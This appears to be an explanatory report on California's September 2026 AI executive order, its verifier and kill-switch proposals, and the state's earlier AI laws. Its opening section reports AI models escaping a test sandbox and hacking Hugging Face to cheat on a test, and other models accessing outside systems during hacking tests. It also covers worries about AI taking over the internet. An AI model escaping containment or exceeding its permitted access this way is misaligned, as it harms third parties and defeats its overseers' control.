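# Newsom's September 2026 AI order, the 2028 presidential race and the stalemate in Washington

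## The AI alarm of summer 2026 and the offices involved

On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and asks state officials for advice on an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced AI models. News outlets widely describe Newsom, a Democrat, as weighing a run for president in 2028. He signed the order less than seven weeks before the midterm elections. At the time, Congress had passed no AI safety law, and President Donald Trump opposed new regulation of the industry.

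An executive order is a written instruction from a governor or president to the agencies under them. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a handful of large developers build. GPT-5.6 Sol, from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, was one in the summer of 2026. A kill switch would be a tested way to shut down such a model in an emergency, such as a single command that stops every running copy. The outside oversight would come from independent verifiers, which are organizations separate from an AI company that check its safety claims or test its models. METR, a research group that investigated the worst of the summer's incidents, does this kind of work.

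The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists the events that prompted it. Individuals had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. People in the industry, including company leaders, had called for slower AI development. The hacking and the calls to slow down became public between mid-July and mid-September.

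### The July break-ins

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems, without saying whose. On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the outside. The models escaped to the open internet and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test. Wright (2026), in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, describes the episode as an attempt to "cheat" on a cybersecurity test, with no human directing it.

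OpenAI called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by AI, while Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it "possibly the first of its kind". Nobody was hurt and the economic cost was minimal. The incident caused alarm because the models had attacked a company that no one had asked them to attack. Newsom's order calls such events loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set.

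OpenAI's rival Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test transcripts, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reported three cases in which a version of its AI model, Claude, had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left internet access on. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Two of the three organizations didn't know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and it suspended all hacking tests that could reach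 the public internet.

News reports often conflated the two disclosures. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), for example, describes both companies' models as breaking out of their test environments. That fits OpenAI's account better than Anthropic's, in which people had left the models a way out. Rule-makers have reason to distinguish the cases, because the first was a failure of containment and the second began with a staff mistake.

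### The employees' letter

On July 28, between the two disclosures, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the total later reached 1,171. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

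The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If that happens, progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need to buy time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. In the letter, the signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

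The letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow it. The headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, therefore goes further than the letter's text. In that story, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

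### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

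Researchers, some of them prominent, had left both companies over safety before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Skeptics have seen such warnings as the industry's way of making its products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the posts were a "marketing stunt", and a departing employee had no obvious reason to promote the company. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, took up the warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

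On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's posts, the head of the company Coxon was leaving called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

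The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected them to need government support because some forms of this coordination are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

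Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that development halts. He said the slowdown could last no longer than the lead that democracies' companies hold over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but he argued that they made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He said researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

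His competitors answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). His essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls of this kind. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. Within nine hours the heads of four rival laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, three of them in a few words on social media. Berkowitz left open whether they agreed on what "slow" or oversight would mean.

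By September 16, OpenAI had also committed to hosting outside evaluators, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump first responded by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation.

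### Who can do what

Newsom signed the order six days after Amodei's essay. A governor runs the state's agencies and can use an executive order to give them tasks, set deadlines and ask for advice. But a governor cannot use an order to create a duty that needs a statute, which only the Legislature or the voters, by ballot measure, can pass.

Newsom's earlier order N-5-26, of March 2026, for example, told agencies to develop safeguards for the AI products the state buys. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) told clients that the order imposed no immediate new requirements on private companies. Another firm, Baker Botts, agreed that the order was not enforceable in itself, but pointed out that it directs agencies to take steps that will bind companies using AI in the state. An order can therefore affect companies through agencies, within the powers those agencies already have.

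The September order works the same way. It closes with a statement that it creates no enforceable rights. The kill switch appears only on a list of possible "amendments to existing state laws", so companies did not immediately have to build one.

Requiring one takes a law passed by the Legislature. The governor can sign or veto a bill, and a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an AI bill that included a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revives parts of that bill. In 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. The week before the order, he signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a way for the state to certify independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a state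 registry of AI auditors. Such laws matter outside California because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to Newsom's order.

Congress can set AI safety rules for the whole country. It can also bar states from regulating AI safety, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Under such a ban, SB 53 would lose its force even if Congress had put nothing in its place. By September 2026 Congress had neither set national safety rules nor barred the states from setting their own. The governor's office pointed out in its press release for the order, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen.

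The president signs or vetoes what Congress passes and, like a governor, can instruct agencies by executive order, with much the same limit. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier AI. According to ABC News, it requests that companies share their products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release, but companies can decline. Trump had signed another order in December 2025, aimed at state AI laws. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), a partisan statement from Newsom's office, attacked that order as an attempt at preemption. A president's order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 still took effect in 2026. An order can send federal lawyers to challenge a statute in court, but judges or Congress then decide the matter.

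Most of the people in these offices were short of time that September, with every House seat and about a third of the Senate up for election on November 3. Berkowitz reported that legislators were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session and act on AI. Trump was not on the ballot and cannot run for a third term, so the 2028 race has no incumbent, and it had no declared field yet. Newsom and the other Democrats whom reporters called contenders were weighing a run, but none had a campaign with a published platform.

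Newsom was in his last months as governor. He had presented his final state budget in May, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption*, and term limits require him to leave office in January 2027. Two of the September order's three deadlines fall after he leaves, so his successor will have to meet them.

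## What the September 18 order requires and what it had produced by December

Executive Order N-9-26 has fifteen introductory clauses and three instructions. All three instructions go to California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, and none go to AI companies. The first two require the agency to finish work under SB 813 and AB 1405 earlier than those laws do. The third required it to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to send Newsom recommendations on changing the state's AI safety laws by November 16, 2026, 59 days after the signing.

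The order's introductory clauses range more widely than its instructions. In the signed text from the State of California, Newsom blames the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". He also says California must explore ways to share AI's economic benefits with affected workers, but none of the instructions addresses this. The press release from the Governor of California adds a demand, absent from the order, that Congress and Trump adopt California's framework or at least use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would leave states free to go further, which preemption would prevent. These passages are aimed at a national audience and give some support to Axios's reading of the order as a presidential move, but the instructions themselves deal with administrative deadlines and a request for advice.

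### Earlier dates for SB 813 and AB 1405

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the bill by state senator Jerry McNerney has the agency designate AI auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model as independent verification organizations. Before it can designate any, the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how to judge them and when to suspend or remove a verifier. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. In deciding whether to remove a verifier, the agency must consider factors such as false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

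Because the company under examination usually pays the verifier, the law also includes rules to protect the verifier's independence. A verifier may charge reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier is free of the company's control when it reaches its conclusions. To help with this, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature.

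SB 813 gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to develop and publish these requirements. Newsom's order moves the deadline to May 1, 2027. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so the work is now due four months after that date instead of twelve. By May 1, the agency only has to post the rules for applying. Applications, reviews and the first designations come afterwards, and a verifier's first annual report to the state is due no sooner than a year after its designation. If the agency posts the rules on the day of the deadline, no annual report can be due before May 2028.

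AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates a wider group, namely anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit". This is a check, done on behalf of someone else, of the internal controls and systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to create an online registry of these auditors, set an annual fee and open a channel for reporting misconduct.

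Registered auditors take on duties much like those of financial auditors:

- They must give the client a signed report that covers the results, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limits, including gaps in the access they had.
- They cannot audit their own work, or assign a person who had a material role in the audited work as the client's employee in the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors cannot seek a job with the client during the audit.
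- They must keep their records for at least ten years.

The agency can remove a violator from the registry, after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and can refer the case to the state attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's rules. The Legislature dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, so an auditor may start job talks with the company once the audit is finished.

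AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029 to open the registry. The order moves that deadline up thirteen months, to December 1, 2027. Newsom could do this because the two laws set deadlines for the agency's preparations but do not stop it from finishing early. He could not move up the ban on offering, selling or conducting a covered audit without registering, which still takes effect on January 1, 2029. If the agency meets the new deadline, registration will be voluntary for the registry's first thirteen months.

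According to CalMatters, the registry was originally due to open on January 1, 2027, but the Legislature delayed it by two years. Newsom signed the delay into law on September 9. Nine days later, he ordered the agency to recover a little more than half of that time.

The new dates come with no extra money. The order does not mention funding, and SB 813 makes no appropriation. AB 1405 relies on registration fees, which the agency will not receive until auditors register and cannot spend until the Legislature appropriates them.

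### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an AI company to let anyone examine its models. SB 813 states that it does not require a developer to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 imposes its duties on the auditors. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore wrong about the requirement.

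The first version of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to hire a verifier, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted the presumption. The Legislature removed that provision, and under the final law an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A company that pays for an audit gets a piece of evidence for a future lawsuit and perhaps some credibility with customers. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

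The two laws thus help create a supply of qualified examiners but do little to create demand for them. Newsom's order speeds up the supply, and its third instruction is about creating demand.

### The four proposals

The third instruction concerns the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending state law in at least four ways.

All large frontier developers would have to embed a designated verification organization on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Amodei had proposed something similar six days earlier, and Anthropic had committed to hosting outside evaluators. The state's version would also apply to companies that had made no such commitment, and the evaluators would come from a list controlled by the state. It would reverse a clause in SB 813, which Newsom had signed the previous week, that made hiring a verifier optional.

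**Outside checks of safety documents.** Companies already have to file safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Under this proposal, a verification organization would have to check them against standards that such an organization had found adequate. The governor's press release is inconsistent about the role of third parties. In its opening summary they "write" the safety plans, but in a later list they verify them, as in the order. The difference matters because a body that wrote a company's plan would be a poor choice to check it. If the check were a covered audit, AB 1405 would forbid this, because registered auditors cannot evaluate their own work under that law.

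Developers would have to create a **kill switch** for frontier models, and a verification organization would have to confirm on an ongoing basis that it works. The order does not define the term or specify who could use the switch, in what circumstances, or how much would have to stop.

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can shut it down by cutting the power or blocking access. Copies running in other companies' data centers are harder to reach, and a copy that someone has stolen or that the developer has released for download is nearly impossible to recall. An agent that has broken into another company, as OpenAI's models did in July, could also leave programs running there after it is shut down. The more hospitals, banks and other businesses depend on a model, the more damage a false alarm would do, and a verifier would have to test the switch without causing that damage.

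**Wider incident reporting.** AI companies must report any "critical safety incident", and the state would update its definition of that term to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would not qualify on that ground. The order calls for a definition that covers the recently reported cases.

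The last of these is the easiest to put into law because it extends a duty companies already have. The kill switch, the one that made the headlines, is the hardest.

### "Mandate" or "study"

News outlets described Newsom's order quite differently. Cirrone (2026), in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, for Fox Business, used "mandate" in the headline, although the article's summary calls the switch "proposed". According to Kuang's headline for the news site CalMatters, Newsom ordered "new AI safety rules for state agencies", and the page's summary describes agencies drafting rules that include a kill switch. CNN's headline on Wright's story was more cautious, describing an order Newsom had signed "to consider AI regulation" and the switch as a proposal. For the local news site SFist, the headline of *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to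 Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) described a panel that would "study" the options.

Wright and Ruskin's headlines are closest to the signed text. The order did not require any developer to build, test or plan a kill switch. Kuang's headline is half right. The agency does have to write criteria for verifiers, but that requirement comes from SB 813, and on the kill switch the agency only had to advise the governor. Fox Business's misreading is somewhat understandable, because the governor promised in his press release to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", which is easy to mistake for a decision that California will have one.

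Early reactions show the same gap. Daily Bruin's *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes experts at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying the order could regulate emerging technologies effectively, but only laws that might follow from it could do that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more measured. Its *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the order as a way for California to lead a "much-needed dialogue" about people's anxieties over AI.

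Newsom could have sought binding rules faster by calling the Legislature, which had finished its regular session at the end of August, back for a special session on subjects he chose. He floated this idea to Politico on September 17, the day before he signed the order, but the order does not call a special session. Two months later, his office was still presenting the changes as recommendations.

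### The four advisers

On September 23, five days after the signing, Newsom named the people who would advise the agency. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists four:

- Jason Goldman, the White House's first chief digital officer, who was among the early product leaders at Google and Twitter and sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
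- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford University professor who studies the governance of new technologies and was a senior adviser to the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

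Goldman, Nelson and Reich all held their federal posts under Democratic presidents. None of the four biographies mentions a current job at a frontier AI company, which supports the group's claim to independence. But technical feasibility was one of the questions in the order, and the group is stronger in law, policy and institutions than in engineering large computer systems. The governor's office said the four would also engage with technical researchers on AI safety.

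Their statements suggest they saw the kill switch as an open question. Goldman wrote that the order addresses some of the hardest questions in the field, including "whether a model can be reliably shut down". Nelson and Reich wrote mainly about independent assessment, and neither mentioned a switch. The announcement refers to a "potential" kill switch, a word missing from the headline of the press release five days earlier.

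### The November report

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, two days after the deadline for sending recommendations to the governor and fifteen days after the midterm elections. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency developed the report in consultation with the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations are therefore the agency's, and the experts advised on them.

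The recommendations go well beyond the questions in the order:

| Subject | Proposal to study, September 18 | Recommendation, November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verifiers | Verifiers on site at large frontier developers, with periodic audits | Mandatory independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment |
| Safety standards | Outside verification of companies' safety documents, against standards a verifier finds adequate | Baseline standards set by the state, which all AI companies must follow |
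| Incidents | A wider definition that includes loss of control | Expanded reporting of safety incidents |
| Shutdown | A kill switch for frontier models, with ongoing checks that it works | Verified company protocols for shutting models down, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not mentioned | State power to cap its development and use, and more transparency about it |

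The most important change may be in who sets the standards. Under SB 53, each large developer writes the safety framework that it must then follow. The September proposal would have added an outside check, but still based on the company's own framework. The agency now wants the state to set at least a minimum safety standard. A company could then no longer pass by setting itself an easy target. But state officials would need enough expertise to write standards for a technology that changes within months, and to keep rewriting them.

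It is less clear who would have to follow the standards. The order's proposals concern frontier models and their large developers. The governor's summary refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, read literally, would include small startups and university projects. But the same summary refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the wider wording may just be imprecise. A bill would have to specify which developers are covered, and the cost for smaller companies depends on that definition.

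The agency answered one of the questions about shutdown that the order had left open. Under its proposal, the company would build and maintain the means of stopping its model, and the state could order the company to use them in an emergency. A state official would gain the power to switch off a product that people and businesses around the world rely on, and a law would have to define an emergency and specify whether the company could appeal. Both September releases had "kill switch" in the headline, but November's used "emergency shutdown authority" instead.

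The cap on recursive self-improvement is entirely new. The governor's office describes the danger as a model that "can design its own successor without human input". Under that strict definition, a company could avoid the cap by having one employee approve the model's work. A useful cap would have to measure how much of the research AI does. Regulators would need that information before they could enforce a limit, which is presumably why the recommendation also includes transparency about automated research and development.

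The governor's office justified the recommendations by citing "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It contrasted the recommendations with the "voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". The contrast is fair for the agency's proposals, but SB 813, which the same release presents as part of California's framework, is also voluntary.

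Newsom's office promoted the report nationally. A day later it published Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), whose full title refers to leaders "from across the country" celebrating the framework. The office's own collection of praise is poor evidence of how others received the report, but it shows that Newsom wanted a national audience. The recommendations were due before he left office, so the proposals came out under his name. That timing is consistent with presidential ambitions, but equally consistent with the ordinary explanation that he had less than four months left and could hardly have asked for advice any later.

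### The emergency brake and the next governor

On December 1, Newsom said that no one can find a kill switch. He instead described an "emergency brake" that would slow a model or its development before stopping it. He also promised another executive order.

The remark partly answers the order's question about technical feasibility, and it counts against the idea that put the order in the headlines. It also bears on the November report's recommendation. Authority to order an immediate shutdown is of little use if the company cannot carry one out, so that authority depends on the other half of the recommendation, which would require companies to first develop shutdown protocols and have them verified. A brake is in some ways easier to use. Officials could limit what a model may do, or delay the training of its successor, with much less disruption than turning off a service, so they might act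 sooner and on weaker evidence. But a brake would be slower to contain agents that were already attacking other systems, which is the kind of incident that prompted the order.

Another order from Newsom could not require a developer to install a brake, any more than the first could require a kill switch.

Newsom's orders also depend on his successor. Xavier Becerra, a former California attorney general and US health secretary, won the November election for governor and has pledged to act when he takes office in January. He can keep N-9-26, amend it or rescind it. If he rescinds it, the agency would go back to the dates in the two laws, January 2028 for the verifiers' application rules and January 2029 for the registry. If he keeps it but the agency runs late, nobody can sue to enforce the earlier dates, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

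### What still needs a statute

Becerra will need the Legislature to carry out almost everything in the November report. Lawmakers would have to amend the clause in SB 813 that keeps verification optional to make it compulsory. Outside checks of safety frameworks and wider incident reporting would change companies' duties under SB 53. SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 give no state body the power to write safety standards, order a shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, so those measures would need new legal authority.

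The newly elected Legislature is due to convene on December 7. Even with a willing governor, it may not produce binding rules quickly. According to GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would allow a bill to take effect immediately, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

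This timetable gives the order's first instruction more practical value than the kill switch, which got more attention. A law cannot sensibly require companies to admit state-approved verifiers until the state has approved some. Under SB 813's schedule, the agency might not have published the application rules until January 1, 2028, the day such a law could take effect. With the rules out by May 2027, the agency would have eight months before that date to approve the first verifiers.

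## Newsom's record on AI regulation from the 2024 veto to the order

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Two years later he was asking for advice on similar requirements. He had moved toward them in steps, some of them well before the alarm of summer 2026.

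### The 2023 order and the bills of 2024

Newsom signed his first AI order, N-12-23, on September 6, 2023. It dealt mostly with the state's own use of generative AI and required nothing of the companies that build the models. Agencies responded with purchasing guidelines, staff training and pilot projects, according to the 2026 order. They also began to study how AI might threaten the power grid and other critical infrastructure.

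A year later the Legislature sent him many AI bills, and he signed 17 of them within 30 days. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) lists the 17, most of which regulate a particular use of the technology, such as sexually explicit deepfakes, digital copies of performers, political advertisements or health insurers' coverage decisions. SB 896 has the Office of Emergency Services assess AI threats to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing such a catastrophe, but none of the 17 did.

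### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover only the largest models. The final text in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

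Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that others had stolen or downloaded. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to consider whether shutting down could disrupt critical infrastructure.

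The attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million for a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold.

| Subject | SB 1047, August 2024 | Order N-9-26, September 2026 | Comparison |
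|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | A "kill switch" for frontier models | Same aim, but the order does not define the switch |
| Checks on the shutdown | Part of a yearly compliance audit | Ongoing checks by an independent verifier | The order's checks would be more frequent |
| Audits | Once a year from 2026, by an outside auditor | Periodic audits by verifiers based on site | Both compulsory; the order's verifiers would need state approval |
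| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some cases of a model acting on its own | A wider definition that includes loss of control | The order proposes no new deadline |
| Data centers | Operators able to shut down customers' models | No proposal | Only in SB 1047 |
| Status | Vetoed | Still only proposals in early December 2026 | Neither has legal force |

If Newsom had signed the bill, its shutdown and audit requirements would have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they might not have prevented the break-in. The bill banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and the break-in happened during a test. The shutdown requirement would have helped only after someone noticed the problem.

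The vetoed bill's reporting rule might have made more difference. A reportable incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require that someone be hurt first. Newsom's order asks for advice on a wider definition, which revives a third part of the bill, in addition to the audits and the kill switch.

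### The veto and the reaction to it

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected above all to using a model's size and cost to decide what to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the biggest could give people "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill was too strict because it applied tough standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what models could do.

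In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He added that California might be right to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He gave no opinion in the message on shutdowns or audits.

Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that by Newsom's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers, supported the bill. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text.

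Both of Newsom's complaints are about regulating models by size, which will miss some dangerous small models and catch some harmless uses of large ones, so the charge of inconsistency is not quite fair. Wiener's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because the veto message came when nobody could change the bill and proposed no other way to decide which models to cover.

Opponents of the bill had warned mainly about the economy. OpenAI said the bill risked driving businesses out of California (Fortune, 2024), and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, urged Newsom not to sign it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), she thanked him afterwards for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Few small firms or universities could have spent $100 million training a model, so the bill would have affected them mostly indirectly,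 for instance if large developers had stopped releasing models for others to build on. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the veto to the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop workable safeguards. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, meaning a study of how their abilities and risks were developing.

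In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more openness from developers, independent assessment of their safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The report gave Newsom expert support for several ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

Requiring evidence of danger before regulating also has a drawback, because that evidence may come in the form of an accident. A 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove useless, but that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible".

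Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.
- They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

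Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or audits. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability. The penalties are also much smaller than under SB 1047. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford to pay $1 million.

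But SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 largely because it used the scale of training to decide which models to regulate, yet he signed SB 53 a year later. He could reasonably have cared less about the threshold because SB 53 mostly required developers to publish and report information. Even so, he had given up his main stated objection, at least in practice, ten months before the July break-ins.

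### The orders of March and May 2026

With SB 53 in force, Newsom returned to executive orders, signing N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. The order uses the state's purchasing power. It directs two state departments to develop certifications in which companies that want to sell AI to the state describe their policies on matters such as harmful bias and civil rights. The Governor of California's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), presented the order as a response to a federal government that "dismantles contracting standards".

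The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accused Newsom of contradicting himself. It argued that he had "implemented the exact framework he decried in 2024". The order did not define terms such as "harmful bias", and it would hold a tool that summarizes meeting notes to the same standards as one that predicts crime. R Street also objected that SB 1047 had gone through hearings, amendments and votes, while Newsom issued the order alone. (It dates the veto to September 9, twenty days too early.)

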